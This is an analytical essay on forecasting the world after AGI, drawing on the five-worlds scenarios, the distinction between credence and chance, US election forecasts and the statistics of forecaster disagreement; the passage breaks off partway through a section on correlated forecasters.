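# Does uncertainty about the future after AGI mean a wide range of outcomes, and how should one prepare?

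## What does it mean to say that the future after AGI is uncertain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The post-AGI future is what happens to people, economies and political power once AGI exists. When AGI will arrive is a separate question, because people who agree on the date can still expect opposite outcomes. Forecasters disagree about the date too. Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, and that substantial disagreement remains.

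Any forecast about AGI depends on how the term is defined, and definitions vary so much that on the loosest ones the post-AGI future has already begun. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of a scientific review that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, which they score from 0 to 100% using test batteries designed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions because human thinking is not itself general. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much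 the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tried to fill that gap by comparing the model with the tests researchers have proposed.

### Five worlds

What might it look like? Two computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sort the possibilities into five and give them joking names:

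- AI-Fizzle: progress runs out of steam, and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but far short of what people hoped for.
- Futurama: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, remains a tool in human hands, and does much more good than harm.
- AI-Dystopia: much the same technology feeds surveillance, wipes out jobs and enriches a tiny elite.
- Singularia: AIs that improve themselves leave humanity far behind and treat it kindly, like benevolent gods.
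- Paperclipalypse: AIs just as powerful are hostile or indifferent to humanity, and it dies out.

Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities. They deliberately chose extreme cases, and they allow that the real future may be a mixture of the five scenarios or fit none of them. AI-Fizzle is arguably not a post-AGI future, since people remain the better choice for most jobs in it. Still, the list shows how widely informed people disagree, and surveys of AI researchers find some who expect very good outcomes and some who fear very bad ones.

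### From disagreement to preparing for everything

A list like this can make it seem that almost anything could happen. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the governments' review, wrote that they still disagreed on questions minor and major. They called the future of the technology uncertain, with a "wide range of trajectories" apparently possible even in the near term, some very good and some very bad. A year later, Bengio and colleagues called the trajectory "deeply uncertain" and wrote that plausible scenarios for 2030 "vary dramatically". Those scenarios were about the pace of progress, which could stall, slow down, hold steady or speed up. It is easy to misread a statement about pace as a statement about what will happen to the people who live with the results.

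Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Experts disagree about what the world will be like after AGI.
2. So each of us should be unsure.
3. So each of us should spread our probabilities widely.
4. So the real outcomes could differ greatly.
5. So we must prepare for all of them.

Each step can fail by itself, even if everything before it is true.

Experts can disagree about what follows AGI without giving a listener much reason for doubt. They may mean different things by "AGI". Someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is AGI and someone who is waiting for a machine that beats every human at every task will describe different aftermaths, but they don't necessarily contradict each other. Or one camp may have worse evidence, and a listener who has checked the evidence can say so.

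A person can also be unsure what will happen without spreading probability over very different outcomes. A voter may have no idea which of two moderate candidates will win an election and yet know roughly what each would do in office.

The move from wide probabilities to wide real outcomes is the least obvious of the failures, and it needs some apparatus, which comes below.

Aaronson and Barak do not recommend preparing for everything. They ask what regulation would do in each of their worlds. In AI-Fizzle it hardly matters, and in Singularia it would be superfluous, except perhaps to speed things up. In Paperclipalypse, if one accepts the assumptions, anything short of the most draconian measures might be futile, so one might want to concentrate on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely one thinks doom is. Their argument assumes that a worldwide halt to AI development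 cannot be achieved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, advocates such a halt, and someone who thought it achievable would draw the opposite conclusion. Either way, a plan has to depend on what action can achieve in each world as well as on how many worlds there are.

### The number in the envelope

Suppose that yesterday someone wrote a whole number from 1 to 100 on a slip of paper and sealed it in an envelope. A guesser who knows nothing else should treat every number as equally likely. Her credence, meaning how likely she thinks something is given what she knows, is 1 in 100 for each number. Chance, by contrast, is how likely something is given the state of the world, regardless of what anyone knows. If the number on the slip is 37, the chance that it is 37 is 1 and the chance that it is any other number is zero, because nothing that happens now can change which number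 was written.

A few terms from statistics make the contrast exact. A probability distribution is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. The mean is the average outcome, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For the guesser, the mean is 50.5. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The guesser's standard deviation is about 29, which is large for a scale from 1 to 100. The distribution of chances puts all the probability on 37, so its standard deviation is zero.

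If we replace the envelope with a lottery machine that will pick one of a hundred numbered balls tomorrow, the guesser's credences stay the same. But if the machine is truly random, the chances are spread out too. Her credences can't distinguish the two cases, so a wide forecast by itself can't establish that the future is open.

Aaronson and Barak modelled their list of possible worlds on one that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo published in 1995. His five worlds correspond to possible answers to some unsolved problems in mathematics, the best known of which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians may be very unsure of the answer, but it is already fixed. As Aaronson and Barak put it, the question there was "which world have we Platonically always lived in, without knowing it". They think AI is different, because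 its effects depend on human discoveries, laws and social choices as well as on mathematical limits, and humanity could move from one of their worlds to another.

Some questions about AGI may already be largely settled by facts about computation and learning that no one has worked out yet. These include how hard it is to build a very capable machine that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether present methods will reach a limit. Other questions seem to depend more on chance, such as which company builds AGI first, who holds office that year, and whether an accident frightens governments in time.

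### Possible worlds and future branches

Credence and chance are easy to mix up because people who write about AI risk often talk of "worlds", as in "the worlds where AI is easy to control". They usually mean ways things might be, for all they know, which is a matter of credence. But the word also brings to mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes this as the view that all the possible outcomes of a quantum experiment occur, each in its own world. Worlds in this sense branch off from the present, and how common they are is a matter of chance. One can use this picture without accepting the physics, by thinking of branches as the different ways events could go from today onward, some with a higher chance than others.

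A person can imagine two outcomes even when nearly all the futures ahead of her contain the same one. For example, someone starts a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63. She doesn't know whether she made a mistake in the code, so she can imagine the program printing the right answer or a wrong one. If she made a mistake that leads to 62, the machine will print 62 in practically every branch from that moment, except the rare one in which a cosmic ray disturbs the memory.

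The same may hold for AGI. Suppose a forecaster's credence that it goes well is 50%. She might believe that the chance really is 50%, so that good and bad endings are equally common among the branches. Or she might believe that the chance is either 99% or 1%, and consider each equally likely, which also averages to 50%. If a good ending counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the variance of her forecast is 0.25 in both cases. In the second case, about 96% of that variance comes from her not knowing which chance is the true one, and about 4% from chance itself. She is then as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no question, even though she thinks nearly all branches from today end the same way.

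Unlike a computer, the Earth is full of chaotic processes in which tiny disturbances grow until they alter the weather, and with it meetings, journeys and births. Over a decade or two, some branches will surely end differently from the rest. This is a good objection to the claim that all branches must share one fate, but a much weaker objection to the claim that nearly all do, since that claim allows for exceptions. The proportion that share a fate also depends on when the branches split, because histories that split fifty years before AGI have far more time to diverge than histories that split the week before. Nobody has a way to measure this proportion, so forecasters should be unsure about it too.

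Research can reduce uncertainty about something already settled but unknown, like the contents of a sealed envelope, but uncertainty about a chance event, like a lottery draw, lasts until the event happens. Effort can still matter when most branches agree, because the programmer who finds her bug before she presses the key changes the outcome in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* says that people's choices will determine the future of AI. This is a claim about causes, and it could be true even if those choices were easy to predict and chance played almost no part in them.

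### Four senses of "a wide range of outcomes"

Someone who has kept credence and chance apart can still mean several things by a wide range.

People who call the future after AGI uncertain may mean that there are many kinds of outcome. How many depends on how one groups them. In the comments under Aaronson and Barak's essay, the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards a cyborg's life as heaven, hell or neither. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, has five main stories with two endings each. CFG built the stories around how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it, and picked them for diversity as well as plausibility so that governments could test policies against them. That is a sensible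 way to test policies, but a list chosen for diversity will look diverse whatever the future holds, and its length doesn't show how probable any item on it is.

Or they may mean that the outcomes lie far apart on some scale, which this report calls spread. The number of outcomes is a poor guide to spread. A hundred different results evenly spaced between 49 and 51 have a standard deviation of about 0.6, while two equally likely results, 0 and 100, have a standard deviation of 50. Spread also depends on the scale chosen. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are close together if the scale is the power of the machines, but almost as far apart as possible if it is the number of people alive afterwards.

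A third person means that small events could change the outcome. In the CFG scenario called Plateau, the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors flee, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, it succeeds, rivals learn its secrets, and freely circulating copies set off a wave of automated hacking. Whether a bigger run of that design would work may have been a settled fact about the method long before the run began, even though the story makes it look like a coin toss. In that case, the two endings reflect only what the reader doesn't know, and the run reveals the answer. A scenario that depended on a close vote, or on whether one engineer noticed a warning, would be a better example of a future that small events could change.

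Finally, they may mean that the outcomes differ greatly in how good or bad they would be. Such differences can arise even when the technology is similar. Aaronson and Barak give Futurama and AI-Dystopia similar technical assumptions, and they add that the same future might count as Futurama for some people and as AI-Dystopia for others, just as people now disagree about whether to judge industrial civilisation by the billions it lifted out of poverty or by the inequality that remains. Isaac Grosof, another commenter, did not much mind whether the beings who inherit the future are human, so long as their lives are interesting and joyful. Grosof could therefore count a world without people among the good outcomes, while a forecaster who agreed on every fact but cared above all about human survival would count it among the worst.

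## How does this differ from not knowing who will win an election?

Before an American presidential election, millions of people don't know who will win, but they expect one of two people to take office on a set day in January. If uncertainty about the post-AGI future were this narrow, we would have much less reason to prepare for everything.

### The odds and the margin

People usually sum up an election forecast in one number, the chance that a given candidate wins. That number doesn't tell you how far apart the possible results lie. Suppose A is running against B, and call A's share of the vote minus B's the margin, in percentage points. A forecaster's probabilities for the margin might follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which puts about 95% of the probability within two standard deviations of the mean. Here are three such forecasts:

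| Mean margin | Standard deviation | Chance that A wins | Range holding about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | B by 6 to A by 6 |
| 0 | 12 | 50% | B by 24 to A by 24 |
| A by 10 | 4 | 99% | A by 2 to A by 18 |

Raising the standard deviation from 3 points to 12 makes the range of likely margins four times as wide but leaves the odds even. When the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, A is almost certain to win, because a tie is two and a half standard deviations below the mean. Yet the margin is less certain than in the top row, where either candidate is equally likely to win.

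Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of going well has stated the odds but not how good or bad the outcomes could be. She might expect life to get slightly better or slightly worse, or she might expect either paradise or extinction. Someone could also be 99% sure that AGI will make people richer without knowing whether incomes will rise by a tenth or a hundredfold.

### Clinton's chances in 2016

In the last days of the 2016 campaign, forecasters working from much the same polls put Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump anywhere from 71% to over 99%. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found that the national polls were close to the result. They had Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. But a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to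 whoever wins there. Eight states had average polling margins of 3 points or less.

The forecasters differed mainly in how they treated polling errors shared across states. A candidate who is narrowly ahead in many states is fairly safe if each state's polls miss for their own local reasons, because the misses tend to cancel. But if pollsters everywhere make the same mistake, all her leads shrink together. Kennedy and colleagues found that many state polls in 2016 made the same mistake of not correcting for the overrepresentation of college graduates, who answer surveys more readily than other people and were more likely to support Clinton.

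Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, showed how much Clinton's estimated chance of winning depended on the size of the shared error. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016), he reduced his forecast to a lead and an error. The lead, 2.6 points two days before the vote, was how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. The error was how far off he expected that lead to be. With the curve he used, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, an error of 0.5 points gives Clinton a 99% chance of winning, 1.1 points gives her 95%, and 5 points gives her about 68%, close to the rival site FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Wang could find no precedent for a 5-point error against the front-runner.

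By election morning Clinton's lead had fallen to 2.2 points. In *Final Projections 2016* Wang assumed an error of 1.1 points and put her chance of winning at 93%. After the vote, in *Looking ahead*, he admitted he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five, and said this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower figures elsewhere.

HuffPost, one of the confident forecasters, did account for shared error. It linked the states in its simulations and still gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning, so forecasters disagreed about how strongly to link them. HuffPost's forecast also resembles the bottom row of the table, because it had Clinton almost certain to win, but with anywhere from 271 to 374 electoral votes.

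The chance of winning several states depends heavily on how strongly their results are linked. FiveThirtyEight had put Trump's chances in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin at between 16.5% and 23%. Multiplying the three figures gives a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three states. *Epic Fail?*, published in *Chance*, calls this calculation misleading because it treats the states as independent. If the results had been perfectly correlated, the chance would have been the lowest of the three figures, 16.5%, or about 1 in 6. Trump won all three states by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

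Wang's error also affected his advice on where readers should put their effort. He told them the presidential race was "basically settled" whether the probability was 91% or 99%, so they would do better to work on campaigns for Congress. At 70%, that would have been poor advice. The HuffPost forecaster later concluded, in an essay for the Center for Politics, that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice".

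### The toss-up of 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecasters agreed that they couldn't pick a winner. The Independent reported that Nate Silver, who founded and later left FiveThirtyEight, simulated the election 80,000 times, and Kamala Harris won 50.015% of the runs.

An election with even odds can still end in a lopsided result. On 30 October 2024, 538's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away* gave Trump a 52% chance of winning and Harris 48%, but it also gave a 60% chance that one of them would pass 300 electoral votes, a blowout for so divided a country. To pass 300, Harris needed five of the seven swing states and Trump needed six.

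*538's final forecasts for the 2024 presidential election* (Morris, 2024) listed the final polling averages for the seven swing states on the morning of the vote. Trump led in four, by at most 2.1 points, and Harris in three, by at most 1. The forecasters expected the polls to be off by 3.8 points on average, mostly in the same direction everywhere. A uniform shift of just over 1 point towards Trump would have given him all seven states and 312 electoral votes, and a shift of just over 2 points towards Harris would have given her all seven and 319. Trump won all seven, with 312. One result can't confirm a probability of 60%, but anyone who took "50–50" to mean that the result would be close had misread the forecast.

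Silver's *The 128 paths to the White House* counts the ways seven states can split between two candidates. If each state were a separate coin toss, each of the 128 combinations would come up about 547 times in 70,000 simulations. In Silver's model in late September, the most common combination came up 15,273 times and the rarest came up twice, so the forecast was far more concentrated than the number of combinations suggests.

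### What an election has

Elections have several features that keep uncertainty about the winner manageable. The post-AGI future has some of these features in part and lacks the others.

The possible outcomes of a US presidential election can be listed in advance, including a tie in the Electoral College, after which the House of Representatives chooses the president. Forecasters of the post-AGI future can complete their list only by adding "something else", and nobody can say what that contains. They can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether humanity survives, but a yes leaves almost everything about the surviving world open.

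Everyone knew that the 2024 election would take place on 5 November, so forecasters knew how much time was left for surprises. Surprises can still come late in a campaign. Kennedy and colleagues report that about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the last week of the 2016 campaign, and that in Wisconsin these voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. By contrast, nobody knows when AGI will arrive, though some people say it already has, and its effects could go on unfolding for generations.

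Election forecasters can learn from past elections. 538 estimated its 3.8-point error from how far polls had missed before. House elections also test many forecasts in one night. Morris listed 66 seats that were in some doubt and expected the less favoured party to win 14 of them, though shared errors make this a weaker test than 66 unrelated contests would be. The record is thinner for the presidency, as Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. AGI forecasters have no earlier AGI to learn from. They can compare it with the industrial revolution or the arrival of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which comparison is apt. Their probabilities may still rest on good arguments, but they have no track record to show how widely they should spread those probabilities across outcomes.

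Election officials count the votes, and nearly everyone accepts the total, including people who hate it. Long-range forecasts about technology are often too vague for people to agree on whether they came true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. "AGI goes well" is vaguer still, because whether it comes true also depends on the values of the person judging it.

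Limits on the winner keep the effects of most elections on people's lives fairly similar, whoever wins. A US president serves a four-year term, can be elected only twice, and shares power with Congress and the courts. On the day Harris and Trump each had an even chance of winning, Morris's middle forecast for the House was a one-seat Democratic majority, so either of them might have struggled to pass laws.

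This last feature may matter most for how widely outcomes could vary. AGI wouldn't remove every limit, since factories would still take time to build and need energy and raw materials. Political limits are less secure. A president who wants to ignore a court needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some will refuse. If machines did that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people. Someone who expects governments to prevent this can reasonably expect a narrower range of futures than someone who doesn't.

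### Where the likeness holds

The comparison is still useful because many people who picture the post-AGI future have a few rival outcomes in mind, much as voters have a few candidates in mind. The real possibilities may or may not cluster like that.

Errors in forecasts about AGI are probably correlated too. People who forecast its effects read the same papers, talk to one another and often share assumptions about how fast AI will improve or how hard it will be to control. If one of those assumptions is wrong, many forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't help much. Accounting for shared errors lowers confident forecasts the most. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2016), two models gave Clinton a 70% and a 99% chance of winning Michigan. Allowing for the 4-point shared error that actually occurred would have cut those chances to 47% and 37%, respectively.

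The outcomes may be linked as well. Suppose a good future requires that engineers keep AGI under control, that no small group seizes power with it, and that most people share in the wealth. If each has a 60% chance, multiplying gives about a 22% chance of all three. But a competent government would make all three more likely, and a reckless one would make them less likely. The chance that everything goes right is then higher than 22%, and the chance that everything goes wrong is higher than the 6% that multiplying gives. Links between states made both extremes more likely in the same way in the 2024 election.

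Forecasters can also overlook a source of error entirely. Ten days before the 2024 vote, Silver, in *The state of play in the 7 states*, noticed that his model didn't allow for a candidate beating the polls specifically in the swing states, although a better campaign on the ground could easily have that effect. When he fixed this, the chance that Harris would win the presidency while losing the popular vote rose from 0.2 or 0.3% to 0.7%. The correction was small, but Silver was on his fifth presidential election and had decades of results to check against. People who model the world after AGI have no comparable results, so they have probably left out more.

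### Planning for two presidents

The two main candidates start preparing for office months before anyone votes, and the law helps both of them. Under the Presidential Transition Act, major-party nominees qualify for help before the election, as do other candidates who are on the ballot in enough states and do well enough in national polls (Center for Presidential Transition, 2024). The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, offers the help within three business days of the last party convention. According to GSA, it includes furnished offices and computers. The candidates' teams use these to choose appointees, contact federal agencies and draft executive orders. The candidates' representatives also sit on a council that guides the agencies through the handover.

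Congress passed the original act in 1963 because it feared that a disrupted handover could be "detrimental to the safety and well-being of the United States and its people". In 2022 it passed a law that also covers disputed results. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each gets the help a winner would get, according to GSA's *Our role in presidential transitions*.

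The losing candidate's transition team always does work that goes to waste, but this waste is small next to the harm of a new government that isn't ready. With two candidates, preparing for every outcome takes only about twice as much work as preparing for one. The work would grow quickly if planners had to treat every detail separately, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions have over a million possible sets of answers. But planners don't need a plan for each of Silver's 128 combinations of states, because the work of taking office depends almost entirely on who wins. The effort needed depends on how many different things one might have to do, so if many post-AGI futures called for the same precautions, preparing for them could take less work than their number suggests.

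Other features of the election case are harder to reproduce for AGI. Each possible result has a team that wants it and knows what it would do next, whereas nobody is campaigning for the futures in which AGI goes wrong by accident. The two teams can also plan at the same time without interfering with each other, but a government that wants to be ready both to speed AI up and to halt it may find that each policy undermines the other. And the winning team has about eleven weeks between the vote and the inauguration to put its plans into effect, with a working government to help it. If AGI led to human extinction, nobody would be left to respond, so any useful preparation would have to come beforehand.

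### When the list of winners leaves out what matters

One might object that this comparison understates how unpredictable an election's consequences can be. In 1860 American voters chose among four candidates, so the possible winners were known. Abraham Lincoln won in November, South Carolina left the Union in December, and the Civil War had begun by April. A perfect forecast of the vote would have identified Lincoln as the winner without predicting the war. On election night in 2016, Wang also expected "shock waves" from a result that everyone had known was possible.

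The objection is right that the contrast depends partly on which questions we compare. "Who will build AGI first?" has fairly few possible answers, and people could forecast it much as they forecast an election. "What will the United States be like twenty years after the next election?" is nearly as open as what follows AGI. The fair comparison is between what follows an election and what follows AGI.

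Even on that comparison, we have evidence about elections that we lack about AGI. Americans held sixty presidential elections up to 2024, and one of them, in 1860, led directly to civil war. That record is a crude guide to the next election, but it gives people a reason to expect the usual limits to hold, though they may not. AGI has no such record, so anyone who expects its aftermath to be as contained as an ordinary election's has to argue that something will limit what AGI's owners, or AGI itself, can do.

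## Does disagreement among forecasters show that the outcome is wide open?

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't necessarily mean that almost anything between their forecasts could happen. People often use the gap between forecasts to judge how varied the aftermath of AGI could be, because there is no earlier AGI to learn from. But one forecaster may be sure that the economy will carry on much as before while another is sure that it will double every few years. Forecasters can also agree when none of them has much idea what will happen.

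### What a pooled forecast contains

A pooled forecast combines several forecasters' probability distributions into one. The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average the probabilities that the forecasters give each outcome. This is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from her distribution.

The variance of such a pool splits exactly into two parts. Write μᵢ for forecaster i's mean, σᵢ for her standard deviation, N for the number of forecasters and μ̄ for the average of their means. Then:

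variance of the pool = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The term with σᵢ² is the average individual variance, which reflects how unsure the forecasters are. The term with μ̄ is the variance of their means, which reflects how much they disagree. The two add up to the total variance because an outcome's difference from μ̄ is its difference from a forecaster's mean plus that mean's difference from μ̄. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the differences from each forecaster's own mean average to zero.

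Suppose three people forecast how fast the world economy will grow each year after AGI:

| Forecaster | Mean growth | Standard deviation | Time for the economy to double at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1 point | 35 years |
| Middle | 10% | 3 points | 7 years |
| High | 30% | 5 points | under 3 years |

The three forecasts have variances of 1, 9 and 25, which average 11.7. Their means average 14% and differ from that average by 12, 4 and 16 points, so the squared differences are 144, 16 and 256, which average 138.7. The pool's variance is therefore 150.3, and its standard deviation is about 12.3 points. About 92% of that variance comes from disagreement among the forecasters.

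The pooled forecast gives only about a 2.5% chance of growth between 16% and 22%, because all three forecasters think growth in that range is very unlikely. Someone who heard only "14%, give or take 12" would probably picture a broad hump centered on 14%. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would give the same range about an 18% chance.

Now suppose that all three forecasters say 10%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The pool's standard deviation is also 12 points, almost the same as before, even though the forecasters agree. Learning which forecaster was right would have cut the standard deviation to 5 points at most in the earlier example, but it wouldn't reduce it here.

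Neither pool measures how much the outcome depends on chance. If the low forecaster is right and her range reflects chance, there is very little chance that growth will be more than a couple of percentage points away from 2%, however wide the pool is.

I made up these growth rates for arithmetic's sake, but published estimates also lie very far apart.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes estimates that range from AI adding a few percent to total output over a decade to "explosive" growth, with AI speeding up the production of ideas and replacing human labour.

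### Lessons from economic forecasts

Economists often want to know how unsure people are about inflation or growth but have only a list of best guesses, so many use the spread of the guesses to measure uncertainty. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, illustrates the problem with this using a drawing from Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros. The drawing shows two forecasters whose best guesses are close together. Both have narrow probability distributions on the left side of the drawing and wide ones on the right. Their best guesses are the same on both sides, so anyone who sees only the guesses can't tell whether the forecasters are confident or very unsure.

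*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2009) splits each forecaster's error into a part specific to that forecaster and a part that all forecasters share. The shared part comes from shocks that nobody foresees, such as an oil embargo or a pandemic. Such a shock throws every forecast off by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the disagreement among them. In this model, uncertainty therefore equals disagreement plus the variance of the shared shocks.

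The gap between disagreement and total uncertainty grows as forecasters look further ahead, because more shocks can occur. Suppose each quarter brings an independent shared shock with a variance of 1, while disagreement stays at 4. A year ahead, the shared shocks have a variance of 4, so disagreement makes up half of the uncertainty. Ten years ahead, they have a variance of 40, and disagreement makes up only about a tenth. So even if forecasters agreed about life several decades after AGI, their agreement would be a poor reason for confidence.

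Lahiri and Sheng also note that forecasters can disagree widely while each is confident. This is true of the three growth forecasters, whose disagreement is about twelve times their average individual variance. In the model, disagreement can't exceed uncertainty, so if the model fits them, at least one must be overconfident.

A few surveys allow a direct test of whether disagreement tracks uncertainty, because they ask each forecaster for both a best guess and probabilities across a set of ranges. Using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2007, Lahiri and Sheng found that disagreement was a reasonable guide to uncertainty in stable periods but a poor one when shared shocks were volatile. For the euro area, a Liberty Street Economics analysis of year-ahead inflation forecasts made between 1999 and 2013 found a correlation of essentially zero between the two, and a negative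 one in the years before the financial crisis. Disagreement rose sharply in the crisis and then fell back, while average uncertainty rose more smoothly and stayed almost 50% above its earlier level.

Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, followed individual forecasters in the same survey up to 2017. They measured how far each forecaster's best guesses for growth, inflation and unemployment were from everyone else's, and how wide that forecaster's probability distributions were. After controlling for lasting differences between forecasters and for changes that affected everyone, they found that distance from the others explained almost none of the variation in width. When they compared whole distributions instead of best guesses, they found a statistically significant link, but it was too small to be of much use.

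They also found that some forecasters tend to give wide ranges survey after survey while others give narrow ones, whatever is going on in the economy. So when two AGI forecasters publish ranges of very different widths, part of the difference may be due to temperament.

Rich and Tracy also review studies that found a link between disagreement and uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros themselves found a modest positive link in the US survey. Giordani and Söderlind, with more years of data, found a strong one, although critics object to how they fitted bell curves to forecasts that used only one or two ranges. Boero and colleagues found a strong link in a Bank of England survey once they included the financial crisis, mainly because of what happened at the start of the crisis. They concluded that disagreement is a useful guide to uncertainty only when it changes a lot.

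This last result gives the most support to treating disagreement about AGI as a sign of uncertainty, because that disagreement is far larger than disagreement about inflation. But all these studies test whether disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together over time, and nobody has a long run of surveys about the post-AGI economy to test this with. The studies' horizons are also short. Binder, McElroy and Sheng's *Term Structure of Uncertainty* looks one to five years ahead.

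Rich and Tracy also describe a part of Lahiri and Sheng's model that seems to fit AGI better. Forecasters start with different beliefs and then receive the same public news. If the news is clear, they give it a lot of weight and their forecasts converge, but if it is hard to interpret, they mostly keep their initial beliefs. News about what follows AGI is very hard to interpret, so much of the disagreement may reflect what forecasters already thought about technology, markets and governments.

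### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks other people's disagreement should make your own forecast wider, at least for the date when AI transforms the world. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that most people should have broad timelines, with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. His two reasons match the two parts of a pool's variance. First, well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. To hold one, you would have to think it very unlikely that people as capable as you see things more clearly than you do. Second, many of these people have broad distributions of their own.

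Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who is well known for expecting AGI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability among US presidential terms, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% in all later ones.

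Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He still gave about the same figures in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026.

Kokotajlo's uncertainty is good evidence that confident dates are hard to justify, and would be even if nobody disagreed with him. Arguing from disagreement among forecasters is more contentious.

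### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at weighing it. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right about equally often.

On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga defends, each friend should think the other just as likely to be right. Steadfast views allow the friend who did the sum correctly to stay confident, since her reasoning supports her answer. But the friend who made a mistake feels just as sure, and neither can tell by introspection which one she is. Thomas Kelly holds that the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on what the peers conclude from it. If both have misread strong evidence, they shouldn't settle halfway between their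 mistaken conclusions.

Ord's argument comes close to giving each side equal weight. He says that other people see things more clearly than you "half the time", which is a fair assumption about one peer. But people easily doubt that someone is a peer when her answer looks absurd. If the friend had said that each diner owed $450, more than the whole bill, nobody would split the difference. People who expect 2% growth after AGI and people who expect 30% may each find the other's figure just as absurd, but they have no equivalent of the bill to check it against.

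Even if the friends give each other equal weight, they should conclude that each diner probably owes either $43 or $45, not $44. The same reasoning applied to the growth forecasts gives the lumpy pool, with very little probability between 16% and 22%.

In other cases the middle is the best guess, and the combined forecast should be narrower than the individual ones, even though they disagree. Suppose two surveyors measure a river's width, one getting 10 metres and the other 12, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If their errors are independent, the best estimate is 11 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging their distributions would instead give a standard deviation of about 1.4. So how wide the combined forecast should be depends on whether people differ because of independent measurement errors or because they disagree about how the world works.

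The growth forecasters differ from the surveyors. The low and high means are 28 points apart, more than five times the gap that independent errors of the stated sizes would typically produce. Either at least one forecaster's range is much too narrow, or they are forecasting different things. Each forecaster therefore has some reason to doubt her own range, even if she finds the others' arguments weak. Forecasts of dates conflict less. Ord points out that three forecasters who gave very different medians in 2023 for when remote jobs would be automated had distributions that overlapped a good deal.

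### Shared sources, unequal expertise and different definitions

A large group of forecasters can provide much less information than its size suggests. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of their forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts, and adding a thousand more such forecasters hardly improves it.

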